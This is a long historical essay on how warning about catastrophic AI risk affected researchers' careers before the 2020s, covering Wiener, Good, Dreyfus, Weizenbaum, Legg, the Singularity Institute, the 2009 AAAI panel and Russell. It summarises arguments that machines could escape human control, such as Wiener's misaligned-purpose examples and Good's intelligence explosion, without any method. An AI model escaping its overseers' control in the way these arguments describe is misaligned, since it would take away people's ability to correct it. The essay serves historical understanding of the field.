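# Career incentives for researchers who warned of AI risk before the 2020s

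## What counts as a warning, and how could it help or harm a career?

Decades before artificial intelligence (AI) became a large industry, a few people warned that it could cause a catastrophe, or even human extinction. Most AI researchers dismissed the idea, and any who took it up had to consider what their colleagues would think. How such warnings affected careers is partly a question for historians of science, but it also bears on a current dispute. Critics of AI companies argue that the companies invented the danger to sell their products. That claim is easier to judge if one knows what people stood to gain or lose by giving warnings before there was much to sell.

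The prospects of a student worried about AI changed a good deal in the 2010s. David Krueger joined the deep learning laboratory at the University of Montreal in 2013, and his labmates looked at him as if he were crazy when he first told them what he expected superhuman AI to do to the Earth. (Deep learning, which nearly all of today's AI depends on, is the training of many-layered neural networks, programs that learn from examples.) In the autumn of 2019, a doctoral student with the same fear could apply for a fellowship from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Rutgers GradFund's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* lists the award as $40,000 a year, plus $10,000 in research support and tuition, with a deadline of 25 October. Open Philanthropy listed the programme under "potential risks from advanced AI".

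Comparing Krueger with the imagined applicant doesn't cleanly show a change over time, however, because they were doing different things. Krueger voiced an alarming belief to people whose good opinion he needed, while the applicant was asking for research funding and could get it without alarming anyone.

### Three different acts

An AI risk warning is a public statement by a named person that AI could cause severe harm, usually catastrophe or human extinction. It differs from AI safety research, which is technical work meant to keep AI systems under control and doing what people intend. It also differs from objecting to an employer's product, which someone can do without holding any view about extinction.

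Krueger's remark is a borderline case of a warning, because he made it over drinks and nobody outside the group heard it. But a student's laboratory can affect their career more than the public can, because it is small, people talk, and the professor who runs it will write the student's references.

A forecast of when AI will match human intelligence is also different from a warning, because someone can expect such AI soon and expect it to go well. Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, said in a 2011 interview that there was a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028, according to TIME. People in the field call an estimate of how soon AGI or comparable AI will arrive a timeline. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do practically any cognitive task a human can. (The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term in 1997, and Legg came up with it independently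 in 2002. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Legg defined it as a machine that can do the kinds of cognitive things people typically can, "possibly more".) Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Many colleagues found Legg's timeline absurd. He told TIME that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of deep learning, both thought he was "pretty crazy" for the forecast alone. A warning based on such a forecast was unlikely to seem more reasonable than the forecast itself.

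Hinton later became the best-known researcher to make a career sacrifice to warn about AI. He left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risk, and he put the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10% to 20%, as Fortune (2026) recounts. But he was 75 and had already won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. A student making the same statement in 2013 would have had no Google salary to lose, but much more to fear from a professor's mild disapproval.

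Safety research carried different career risks and rewards. In May 2019 Open Philanthropy picked eight fellows from more than 175 applicants. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class* (2019) lists the criteria as academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning and an interest in making the long-term, large-scale effects of AI a central focus of one's research. The criteria did not include warning the public about AI. One fellow, Smitha Milli at Berkeley, did safety research on how a system could learn what its user wants even when the user behaves irrationally. Another, Aidan Gomez at Oxford, was looking for ways to scale neural networks towards trillions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside them. The next year's call, which UCSB GradPost (2020) passed on to graduate students, was open to "any research topic within AI".

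By then, mild support for safety research was common. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, reports a survey from September and October 2019 of 524 researchers who had published at the two largest machine learning conferences. About 68% wanted AI safety to be a higher priority than it was, compared with 49% in a similar survey in 2016. The questionnaire described safety as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at acting as their operators intend. It did not mention catastrophe, so a respondent could agree with it while thinking Krueger's fears were nonsense. The survey team had also reworded the description since 2016, which may account for some of the rise.

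In the same survey, 31% of respondents said they would resign or threaten to resign if their own organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, and 25% said they would speak out to the media or online. These were only stated intentions, and just 17% of the people approached filled in the questionnaire. Objecting in these ways would have put their jobs at risk, but not necessarily their standing in the field, since 58% of respondents strongly opposed other researchers working on such weapons. An objector might well have lost a salary and gained the respect of other researchers. Krueger's position in 2013 was closer to the reverse, since he kept his place in the laboratory and any harm was to his reputation.

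### How people built careers in machine learning

Where a warning could damage a career depended on who made which decisions. David Patterson, Lawrence Snyder and Jeffrey Ullman, three senior computer scientists, described the system in *Evaluating Computer Scientists and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure*, a memo that the Computing Research Association's board approved in August 1999. In most sciences a researcher's record consists of journal articles. Experimental computer scientists preferred conferences because papers came out in about seven months instead of one to two years, and were read by four or five reviewers instead of the two or three typical of a journal. The leading conferences were also harder to get into than the leading journals.

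Reviewers' criteria matter more here than where they looked. The memo borrows an argument from the computer scientist Fred Brooks. He held that anyone can make something new in a field whose objects are man-made, so novelty alone is no contribution, and the researcher has to show that the new thing is better, for example because it is faster or solves a larger class of problems. An argument that a machine nobody has yet built might escape control has trouble meeting that standard, because it offers no artifact to test and no earlier result to beat. A theorem about when an agent will let its operators switch it off does meet it, as does a benchmark for how a classifier behaves on unfamiliar data. The standard therefore favoured safety research over warnings, even among reviewers who had no prior opinion of either.

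Paper reviewers were badly placed to punish a researcher for a warning. By the 2010s the main machine learning conferences hid authors' names from them, so an embarrassing interview would not normally lead them to reject a paper on another subject. Researchers were more exposed in letters of recommendation. Patterson, Snyder and Ullman called letters from peers the "primary direct means of assessing impact", and suggested choosing the writers from a candidate's collaborators, competitors and industrial colleagues. They granted that such writers might be biased, but accepted this in order to get first-hand evidence. A letter names the candidate, who usually never sees it, and a lukewarm one is enough to hurt an application. Letters also mattered early in a career. *Hiring and Promotion Guidance for Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2018, 38% of new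 assistant professors in computing came straight from a doctorate and only 15% had held a postdoctoral post. For many candidates, then, much of the evidence came from people who had known them as students.

Grants worked in a similar way, with panels of other researchers ranking proposals for government agencies. A panel that thought AGI was a fantasy would presumably mark down a proposal that took it seriously, though the applicant could often describe the same work as research on reliability without mentioning AGI. Universities used letters again when deciding, after several years, whether to grant a professor tenure, which is a permanent post. Colleagues could still laugh at a professor who had tenure, but they could do much less to harm the professor's career.

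Warnings could also harm a career less visibly, by taking time away from writing research papers. The Computing Research Association interviewed more than 75 heads of academic and industrial computing units in autumn 2013, and its committee later urged them to reward quality and impact over quantity. This recommendation suggests that many departments were counting papers. An essay on superintelligence for the general public would not have added to that count.

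Companies then changed researchers' incentives by hiring more of them and paying them well. Around 70% of people with a PhD in AI now take jobs in industry, compared with 20% two decades earlier, according to Eastwood's *Study: Industry now dominates AI research*, a summary for MIT of a 2023 paper. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021), a statistical study of who left universities for companies, found that deep learning specialists were much more likely to leave than other AI researchers, and that companies tended to recruit the influential ones. In *AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations*, Metz (2018) reported that AI specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and stock, based on accounts from people who worked at the big technology companies or had considered their offers.

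Industry jobs gave researchers a way to avoid depending on a sceptical professor, but their employers had products to protect. Industry salaries are also the benchmark for any money offered for safety work. A $40,000 stipend was generous for a doctoral student, but anyone who could win that fellowship had plenty of better-paid options after graduating. OpenAI is a harder case. Elon Musk and others founded it in 2015 as a non-profit, and its recruiters told candidates that it would avoid creating technology that could endanger people. It paid its top researcher, Ilya Sutskever, more than $1.9 million in 2016, so working at a place that talked about danger could clearly pay very well by then. But his salary is poor evidence that anyone was paying for warnings, because he told Metz that he had turned down offers several times higher, and OpenAI was paying for the same skill in deep learning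 that Google had paid for.

### Kinds of cost, kinds of reward

Four kinds of harm recur in this history, and some are much easier to document than others. Ridicule is the easiest, because people remember it and retell it. It lowers a researcher's standing among peers and may or may not lead to anything worse. Lost opportunities leave almost no record, since a student whom a professor quietly decides not to take on seldom learns why. Lost funding falls between the two, because applicants know they were rejected but can rarely prove the reason. Dismissal is conspicuous and mainly threatens those who object to an employer's product, because a company has a direct interest in its product that a university seldom has in the question of whether AGI is dangerous. The surviving evidence will therefore tend to include many anecdotes of mockery and few cases of careers that never started, and the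 lack of such cases does not show that there were none.

The rewards were money, positions, attention and standing among peers. Attention came from journalists and readers, so a researcher who told a newspaper that machines might take over could gain attention while losing standing.

How much a warning affected a career depended on who heard it. Legg used to raise AGI and its risks with people applying for jobs at DeepMind, to "see how they react to it". He told TIME that many people found such talk "completely bonkers", and he wanted colleagues who could be comfortable with it. Candidates who took the subject seriously improved their chances at DeepMind, but might have spoiled their chances at a university by saying the same things in an interview there.

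The effect of a warning also depended on how secure the speaker was. GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), a charity evaluator's notes of an interview, lists Russell as the holder of a named chair at Berkeley and an adviser to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a Cambridge institute concerned with threats to human survival. Sceptical colleagues could think less of him for advising the Centre, but he would still have his chair. The other participants included Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford with no such protection. Six years later, Steinhardt was an adviser at Berkeley to two of the ten students in Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2020 Class* (2020). An early interest in the subject evidently did not have to end a career, although one success is little evidence of the odds, and sitting in on an interview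 is much less risky than giving a warning.

### The period in outline

Before 2012, few people worried about advanced AI, and most of them were outside machine learning. Katja Grace, who writes as worldspiritsockpuppet, describes the AI safety community as decades old in *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies*. Researchers inside the field had reason to distrust grand claims because they remembered the AI winters of the mid-1970s and late 1980s, when funding and reputation collapsed after AI had been oversold.

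In 2012, three researchers in Toronto, including Hinton and Sutskever, made a breakthrough in image recognition. Over the next four years, deep learning moved from the fringe to the centre of the field, and companies started hiring its specialists in earnest. The danger of superintelligence became a subject of newspaper articles and open letters, though many researchers were still irritated to hear about it.

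Between 2016 and 2019, paid safety posts and dedicated grants became a small but recognisable part of machine learning. Competition for them grew quickly. The Open Phil fellowships awarded in May 2019 drew more than 175 applicants, and those awarded a year later drew more than 380.

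## What happened to people who warned before deep learning took off?

Most of the early warnings came from people whose careers were already safe. Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, was 65 and a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) when he lectured on the subject in December 1959. The journal *Science* published the lecture the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. Wiener (1960) argued that people could lose control of learning machines because the machines act faster than anyone can understand them. If a bottle factory is programmed for maximum output, he wrote, its owner may be bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A military machine that learned from war games could win on points and destroy the country if the rules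 of the game did not match what the country wanted. Wiener warned that people had better be "quite sure that the purpose put into the machine" was the one they really wanted.

Part of Wiener's evidence was a checkers program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of learning. Arthur Samuel of IBM, who wrote the program, published a refutation in Science that September. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* reprints a passage in which Samuel denied that a machine has a will. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's or follow from the programmer's. He held to this view four years later, when Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, profiled him for Fortune as a moderate in the field. Samuel granted that someone might in theory build a brain-like machine that acted independently of people, but he thought this about as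 likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

Wiener received the National Medal of Science shortly before he died in 1964, and the dispute seems not to have harmed him in his lifetime. His reputation among AI researchers was worse. Samuel (1981), in comments for a mathematician who was collecting Wiener's papers, wrote of Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He admitted in the covering letter that he had found it very difficult to disagree so much and still write a satisfactory review.

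I. J. Good's warning provoked less argument. Good was a British statistician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. In a 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, he imagined a machine that could outdo any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, leading to an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

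Good's warning was a proviso in an enthusiastic paper, whose opening line was that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Two years later he moved to a university post in Virginia, where he had a long and distinguished career. His case shows that a statistician could speculate about superintelligence without obvious harm to his career, but it is a weak test of how people would have reacted to a more alarmed researcher.

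### The philosopher who said AI would fail

Also in 1965, Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, argued that computers would never match human intelligence because it doesn't consist of following explicit rules. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, a think tank, he used this to explain why work on games, translation and pattern recognition kept starting well and then stalling. Dreyfus later recalled that his colleagues in AI "dared not be seen having lunch with me".

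The written response was fierce as well. Seymour Papert, a leading AI researcher at MIT, wrote in an internal memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), that Dreyfus's facts were "almost always wrong" and that he knew nothing about the technical issues. Papert had some good points. Dreyfus wrote as if a computer could find an item in a long list only by checking every entry, and he tended to treat the failure of one method as proof that no method could work. Papert also enjoyed reporting that a chess program had beaten Dreyfus while one of his papers was in press. Stager and Martinez, in *Why Is A 60-Year-Old AI Argument Suddenly Everywhere?*, side with Papert on the substance and regard the story that Dreyfus was shunned as true but more complicated than the popular version.

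Dreyfus moved to the University of California, Berkeley, in 1968, according to Times Higher Education's *Hubert Dreyfus, 1929-2017* (2017), and stayed there for decades. The move does not look like a demotion. AI researchers could refuse to eat with him, but a philosopher's promotion depended mainly on other philosophers.

The field does not seem to have punished warnings in particular. AI researchers turned on Dreyfus although he had not warned that machines were dangerous, and Wiener, who had, fared better. The comparison is rough, since Wiener was far more eminent. Wiener also accused nobody, whereas Dreyfus accused Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, of making boastful claims and hiding the difficulties. This was the charge that Papert found outrageous, and he complained that doubts about the honesty of AI researchers affected many discussions of their work. The field depended on government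 grants, so it had reason to fear such doubts.

### Weizenbaum's heresy

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, thought his colleagues were behaving childishly towards Dreyfus. He disagreed with Dreyfus's position but made a point of eating lunch with him where people could see them. A decade later, Weizenbaum was in trouble himself.

Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning a user's statements into questions, and was disturbed when people grew attached to it. His 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, argued that computers should not do some tasks even if they can. He set no limit on how intelligent a computer might become, but he thought its intelligence would always be alien to some human concerns because it would not have lived a human life. He also thought computer psychotherapy would teach patients to see themselves as objects,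 and he attacked military funding of speech recognition because he expected governments to use it for eavesdropping. He was warning of severe harm, though not of extinction, and parts of the book were closer to an objection to his colleagues' work.

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" and ran Stanford's AI laboratory, called Joseph Weizenbaum's book "moralistic and incoherent" in his review. In an earlier draft, he also attributed the book's politics to the "new left" and said that a struggle over academic appointments at MIT lay behind the book. Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, compared the "new left" charge to calling someone a "commie" and described the claim about MIT as "bizarre and absurd".

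McCarthy gave some ground within days. In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976), he agreed to take out the "new left" sentence unless he could put it more clearly, said he should reformulate the remark about academic politics, and offered to debate Weizenbaum at MIT. He also worried that outsiders were trying to gain a power of approval over scientific work and that Weizenbaum was helping them. Weizenbaum had called some research "obscene", and McCarthy asked how a poor graduate student in AI could be sure of avoiding it. He also wondered what might happen if Senator Kennedy read the book. The hostility was only partly about whether Weizenbaum was right about computers, and it was also about who would control research.

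Other colleagues were milder. Benjamin Kuipers, at MIT's AI laboratory, told McCarthy that his review was very well done. But Kuipers had also attended a small seminar with Weizenbaum, and in *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book* (Kuipers, 1976) he set out the points he thought good, including that a human must remain responsible for anything a machine does. He left out what he considered the shrill accusations. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel-winning geneticist who worked with AI researchers at Stanford, found both careful analysis and "passionate pleading" in the book (Lederberg, 1976). He disliked the personal attacks on colleagues, but agreed that nobody should trust complex programs just because their designers were clever.

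Weizenbaum kept his career but lost standing within AI. He had been a full professor since 1970, and The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I* describes him as tenured and dates his retirement from MIT to 1988. *Weizenbaum examines computers and society* (ben-Aaron, 1985), an interview in MIT's student newspaper, called his book a best-seller. IEEE's biography *Joseph Weizenbaum* (1995) places him outside the mainstream of the field from the 1970s and mentions his complaints that colleagues were overselling AI. Dreyfus also offended the field by making this criticism.

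The loss can be exaggerated, partly because Weizenbaum enjoyed the role of heretic. "I have pronounced heresy and I am a heretic," he told the New York Times in 1977. Loeb (2021) observes in *The Lamp and the Lighthouse* that people have often treated him as a lone Jeremiah. Yet when Weizenbaum exchanged angry letters with McCorduck and Edward Feigenbaum, a leading AI researcher at Stanford, in the New York Review of Books over his review of a book on Japanese computing, he pointed out that he and Feigenbaum had been friends for more than two decades.

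### Two warnings for the general public

Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, predicted in *March of the Machines* (1997) that machines would become more intelligent than people and take control, perhaps by the middle of the 21st century. The following year he had a surgeon put a radio chip in his arm. He was often in the newspapers, and The Register, a technology news site, named him "Captain Cyborg" and mocked him for years. When the Royal Institution chose him to give its 2000 Christmas Lectures, the AI researcher Simon Colton objected that he did not speak for the field.

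Warwick's reputation clearly suffered, but it is much less clear that the warning was the reason, because people mocked the implants and the publicity at least as much. He gave the lectures, kept his chair at Reading until 2014 and then took a senior management post at Coventry University. Younger colleagues might still have concluded that talking about machines taking over made a scientist look ridiculous.

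Bill Joy had even less to fear from academics, because he was a co-founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a large computer company, when Wired published his essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in April 2000. A conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to merge with intelligent machines, had alarmed him. Joy argued that robots, engineered organisms and nanotechnology were more dangerous than nuclear weapons in one respect, because they could copy themselves, and that people should give up some lines of research altogether. The essay was widely read and attacked. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who both studied technology and society, replied that Joy had left out the ways societies adapt to new inventions. Joy stayed at Sun until 2003 and later became a partner in a leading venture capital firm, with no documented harm to his career from the essay.

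None of these people was a student or a junior AI researcher. Dreyfus was the least established of them, and he worked in another discipline. The survival of their careers is therefore weak evidence of what would have happened to a doctoral student in AI who agreed with Wiener.

### Shane Legg and the "lunatic fringe"

Shane Legg's early career is a partial example. He was a software engineer when he read Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and made a forecast about AI that Hinton and Bengio later thought crazy. According to TIME, he took it seriously enough to go back to university, and in 2003 he began a doctorate at an AI institute in Lugano, Switzerland.

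Legg has said that talking about AGI in the early 2000s put a person on the "lunatic fringe". By then, most AI researchers worked on narrow problems where they could measure progress, such as recognising handwriting or filtering spam. Hardly anyone in a university claimed to be building a general intelligence, and the people who discussed it most were futurists and hobbyists. A researcher who raised the subject seemed to be repeating the promises that had embarrassed the field before, or confusing science with science fiction.

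Legg called his 2008 thesis *Machine Super Intelligence*, but it was mostly mathematics. Its central idea, which he developed with his supervisor Marcus Hutter, was a formal measure of intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is an agent, meaning anything that acts and receives rewards, and μ is an environment it might have to act in. V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment. K is the length of the shortest computer program that describes the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate. An agent scores highly if it does well in many different environments, with the simple ones counting most.

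Nobody can calculate this number exactly, because no program can compute K in general. But one can prove theorems about it, so Legg's examiners had something to check. Legg left whether building such machines was a good idea to the closing discussion, where he wrote that a superintelligent machine would come close to "something approaching absolute power" and urged people to prepare in advance. This order suggests that a student could include a warning in a respectable dissertation but had to earn the degree with the mathematics.

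The thesis won a prize, and Legg took a postdoctoral post at University College London, where he met Demis Hassabis. The two founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman in 2010, and Hutter, Legg's former supervisor, joined in 2019. Legg's interest in AGI did not end his career, though he remembers a lot of eye-rolling at conferences even in 2010. He is also far from typical, since much of his success came from a company he helped start, where he did not need a university committee's approval.

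### The Singularity Institute

Legg's prize had come from the Canadian branch of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which operated outside the universities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer with no degree, founded the Institute in 2000 with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. It originally aimed to bring about superintelligence sooner. Yudkowsky later came to believe that a superintelligent machine would not be kind to people unless someone worked out how to make it so, and the Institute turned to that problem, which he called "Friendly AI". In 2013 it changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI.

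Private donors paid for the work, the best known being the investor Peter Thiel. The Institute's writers published mainly on their own websites and in a few edited books, and rarely in venues that counted towards an academic career. Most AI researchers who had heard of Friendly AI saw no need for it. Alon Halevy, a computer scientist at the University of Washington and an editor of a leading AI journal, thought building a reasonably intelligent system would be so hard that making it friendly would be relatively easy.

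Within this community, someone who found a new way for a well-meant design to go wrong could gain status, readers, an invitation to speak and occasionally a salary. These incentives favoured alarm, since donors would have had little reason to support the Institute if they had decided that superintelligence was harmless or centuries away. But the sums were small by software industry standards, and the status was of little use elsewhere. A blog post that impressed Yudkowsky's readers would not have helped its author get a job in a computer science department.

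The Institute's contacts helped at least one company, DeepMind. From 2006 the Institute ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, where Legg and Hassabis both spoke in 2010. Thiel became one of DeepMind's first investors. By then, being known among people who took superintelligence seriously could help someone raise a good deal of money to build AGI, which is different from being paid to warn about it.

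### The AAAI panel

In 2009, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) gave the profession's own opinion on the long-term future of AI. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who was then AAAI's president, had commissioned the panel in 2008. He chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University, who later reported a change of mood in the field. In its published terms of reference, AAAI mentioned Good's intelligence explosion and asked the panel to respond to concerns about the loss of human control.

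The 25 prominent panellists included Tom Mitchell, who had written a standard textbook on machine learning; Barbara Grosz of Harvard; the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden; and Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun of Stanford. Nobody from the Singularity Institute took part. After months of email and telephone discussion, 19 of the panellists met in February 2009 at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where biologists had debated the dangers of genetic engineering in 1975. The chairs liked the association with that meeting but thought the situations were very different. The biologists had faced sudden advances and had recently paused some of their research, whereas AI researchers openly called their own progress somewhat disappointing.

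Three subgroups divided the work. Milind Tambe's subgroup was originally meant to study the nature and timing of "potentially disruptive advances". In the interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), the corresponding section is headed "Shorter-Term Challenges" and covers privacy, cooperation between people and machines, and how criminals might use AI in computer viruses. David Waltz's subgroup dealt with ethics and law, including who should pay when an autonomous system causes harm and how people might react to machines that imitate emotions.

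David McAllester's subgroup handled the question of control. Horvitz and Selman reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. They associated these ideas with the public, futurists and science fiction writers. The subgroup suggested telling people outside the field about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists felt comfortable, but Horvitz and Selman did not give that explanation in the interim report.

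The same subgroup agreed that it would be valuable to do more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex computer systems, "to minimize unexpected outcomes". Some panellists also wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion and technical work on how likely one was. A young researcher could therefore have cited the panel in a grant proposal on verification, which is AI safety research under another name, but would have had to contradict the panel to publish a warning about superintelligence. The panel controlled nobody's job or grant, and its report is evidence of prevailing opinion rather than of harm to any particular person.

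The exercise was not very successful at reassuring the public. Horvitz's page on AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists press coverage beginning with a July 2009 New York Times article headlined "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man". The panellists were also less united than the report suggested. Horvitz admitted in a radio interview that he had "mixed feelings" about the singularity. McAllester was later asked by email whether anyone had yet explained the scientists' comfort to the public. He replied that many people had supported the wording, but that he personally would not dismiss the possibility of an "AI chain reaction" in the next few decades and was trying his very hardest to make it happen.

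## Why did machine learning researchers avoid the subject?

In the late 1990s, Stuart Russell ran a workshop called "The Big Picture" to interest his colleagues in the long-term effects of AI. He came away with the impression that most people in the field did not want to discuss what major advances would lead to. Other workshops on human-level AI dealt with whether anyone could build it. When GiveWell interviewed Russell in February 2014, he gave four reasons why such a large profession paid so little attention to long-term risks. He also described a gap in the theory, which he considered the main obstacle to research.

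### Russell's explanation

Russell's first reason was that the subject looked unserious. According to GiveWell's notes, he said the idea of machines harming human society had for years belonged to science fiction and to a fringe of the AI community that usually lacked strong technical credentials. Huw Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, ran into the same problem in 2012 while planning the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk with the astronomer Martin Rees and others. Price (2022) recalls in *Risk and Scientific Reputation* telling Rees that people thought some of the Centre's subjects "a bit flakey". Rees agreed and said this was why the project was important. The founders decided to use Cambridge's reputation to make these subjects more respectable.

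Price calls this a reputation trap. A subject has such a bad reputation that anyone who considers it with an open mind risks damaging their own, so respectable people avoid it. Researchers already working on the subject cannot repair its reputation by argument, because nobody respectable is listening. In 2017 the Centre held a workshop for researchers who felt that this had happened to them, including some from the field of AI risk.

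But a bad reputation also saves people time. Nobody can examine every strange claim, and Price grants that history has far more fringe proposals that failed than ones that succeeded. His own favourite example is an Italian engineer's cold fusion reactor. He bet a friend a dinner that it would turn out to be genuine, and in 2015 he thought the evidence was mounting, but no such reactor has come into use, and the physicists who ignored it lost nothing. Price replies that wrongly dismissing a catastrophe does far more harm than wasting some time on a crank. That is a good argument for somebody to investigate, but it doesn't show that an ordinary machine learning researcher was at fault for leaving the job to others.

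Russell also said that experts, who were deeply invested in the benefits of AI, sometimes took talk of risk as an attack on their field by people who disliked technology. He thought they misunderstood the trade-off, because the benefits could be enormous but society would accept advanced AI, like nuclear power, only if it seemed safe. Their defensiveness was partly understandable, since many critics knew little about the field. Bart Selman, who co-chaired the AAAI panel of 2008–09, later gave a talk about how the mood had changed since then. In his slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, he recorded that the warnings of that time had come from outside AI and had struck people as "too alarmist".

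The other two reasons had little to do with feelings. Most experts were busy with near-term problems, and abstract long-term questions would have taken time away from that work. Researchers who ignored superintelligence for this reason ignored most other subjects too. The field was also fragmented, with no international organisation to set standards for designing highly intelligent systems. This helps explain why nobody was responsible for raising the subject, though not why any individual kept quiet.

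Russell thought the biggest obstacle to research was the lack of a technical framework. Researchers had no agreed way to state the problem so that a result would count as progress. For example, one way to build a machine that does what people value is to write a utility function, which gives every outcome a score for the machine to maximise, but nobody knew how to write one that would not recommend something terrible. Training the machine with rewards raises the same difficulty, because someone has to define exactly when it gets the reward. Russell also hoped that a powerful theorem-proving program might check whether the design of a superintelligent agent was safe, but experts disagreed about whether anyone could formally state what the program should check for.

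He suggested a retreat of one or two weeks for about a dozen researchers. He expected that it would then take a few years to publish a framework and get some useful results, after which government agencies might fund a full programme. He thought earlier government funding was conceivable but unlikely. A doctoral student who took up the subject in 2014 could therefore expect several years with little to publish and no obvious grant to apply for. This would have put off sensible people even if all their colleagues had been encouraging. It explains the shortage of safety research better than the shortage of warnings, because researchers could publish a warning, in a newspaper article for example, without a framework.

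### The memory of the AI winters

The last AI winter was long over by 2012, but the people running the field had lived through it. *Between the Booms*, a historian's account in Communications of the ACM, reports that attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986 and bottomed out around 1999. Grants became harder to get, so there were fewer openings for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. The historian found no evidence that established professors left for other areas in large numbers, so younger researchers probably suffered most. Some companies continued the same work under other names, and when neural networks revived, people usually called them machine learning instead of AI.

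Many researchers blamed exaggeration for AI's setbacks. In 1985, before the collapse, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell warned that salesmen's promises could make real progress look insignificant, in a passage reproduced in *Melanie Mitchell on AI hype*. Barbara Grosz, president of AAAI from 1993 to 1995, still had to deal with worries about another winter. In *Whither AI*, Grosz (2005) recalls that part of the task was to predict realistically what AI could contribute over the next decade. Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer, wrote in 2013 that AI had "died" about four times in five decades because of hype. Marcus (2014) quotes him in *Hyping Artificial Intelligence, Yet Again*, an article prompted by an excited newspaper story about brain-like chips.

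Ambition became embarrassing. Nilsson (1995), a veteran of the field, described in *Eye on the Prize* how it had moved from programs with general human abilities to specialised ones. He expected a return to the larger goal. He later complained that a concern for respectability was stultifying some researchers, whom he heard saying "let us not risk losing our respectability" now that they had made solid progress. (The philosopher Nick Bostrom quotes the complaint in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in a passage that Santilli reproduces on a personal website.)

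Nilsson was talking about people who wanted to build human-level AI, and he wasn't warning about anything. But the same caution applied to hopeful and fearful claims, because both assume that machines may become extremely capable. *AI Researchers On AI Risk* quotes a blog post by David McAllester, who had led the AAAI subgroup on control, saying that most computer science academics "dismiss any talk of real success in artificial intelligence". Academics who dismissed the possibility of success had no reason to consider its consequences.

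Machine learning researchers therefore criticised optimists too. In an interview with IEEE Spectrum, excerpted in *Brains, real and metaphorical*, LeCun said that he disliked hearing people describe deep learning as working "just like the brain", because this led to hype. He also said that, as far as he could tell, Ray Kurzweil, the best-known enthusiast for superintelligence, had contributed nothing to the science of AI. According to Fortune (2017), Michael Jordan, a leading machine learning researcher at Berkeley, complained that year of an "era of enormous hype" about deep learning and thought that chatbots were essentially performing parlour tricks.

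Even someone raising money to build AGI could find the word hard to say. A journalist's account on the website of SPE, a society of petroleum engineers, describes Demis Hassabis on stage in August 2010, the month before he and Legg founded DeepMind. Hassabis said he would talk about different approaches to building, stalled, and then said "AGI". The journalist thought he had just realised he was stating his ambition aloud, but he may simply have been nervous.

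Krueger, who had worried about AI risk as a student in Montreal, wrote in *Facing AI extinction* (2023) that the main reasons for his colleagues' lack of concern were "cultural and historical". He argued that after several failed waves of hype, researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded, and were too quick to dismiss the question as science fiction when outsiders raised it. In his experience, researchers often did not know the arguments they were dismissing.

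Distrust of large claims had served the field well. Anyone who had discounted every forecast of imminent human-level AI since the 1950s would have been right each time and avoided some bad investments. But someone following this rule would also discount the latest forecast, however good the argument for it. Still, anyone who follows the rule sincerely has concluded that there is little to fear from AI, so they are not hiding a fear of it.

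### Bengio and self-image

Yoshua Bengio gives a more personal explanation in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023). He had worked on neural networks since 1986 and ran the Montreal laboratory that Krueger joined. In 2019 he read and evaluated a draft of *Human Compatible*, Russell's book on the danger of machines whose aims differ from ours. He says he understood the argument intellectually but had not digested what it meant for him and his career. He continued to feel good about his work, "somehow looking the other way" when it came to catastrophe.

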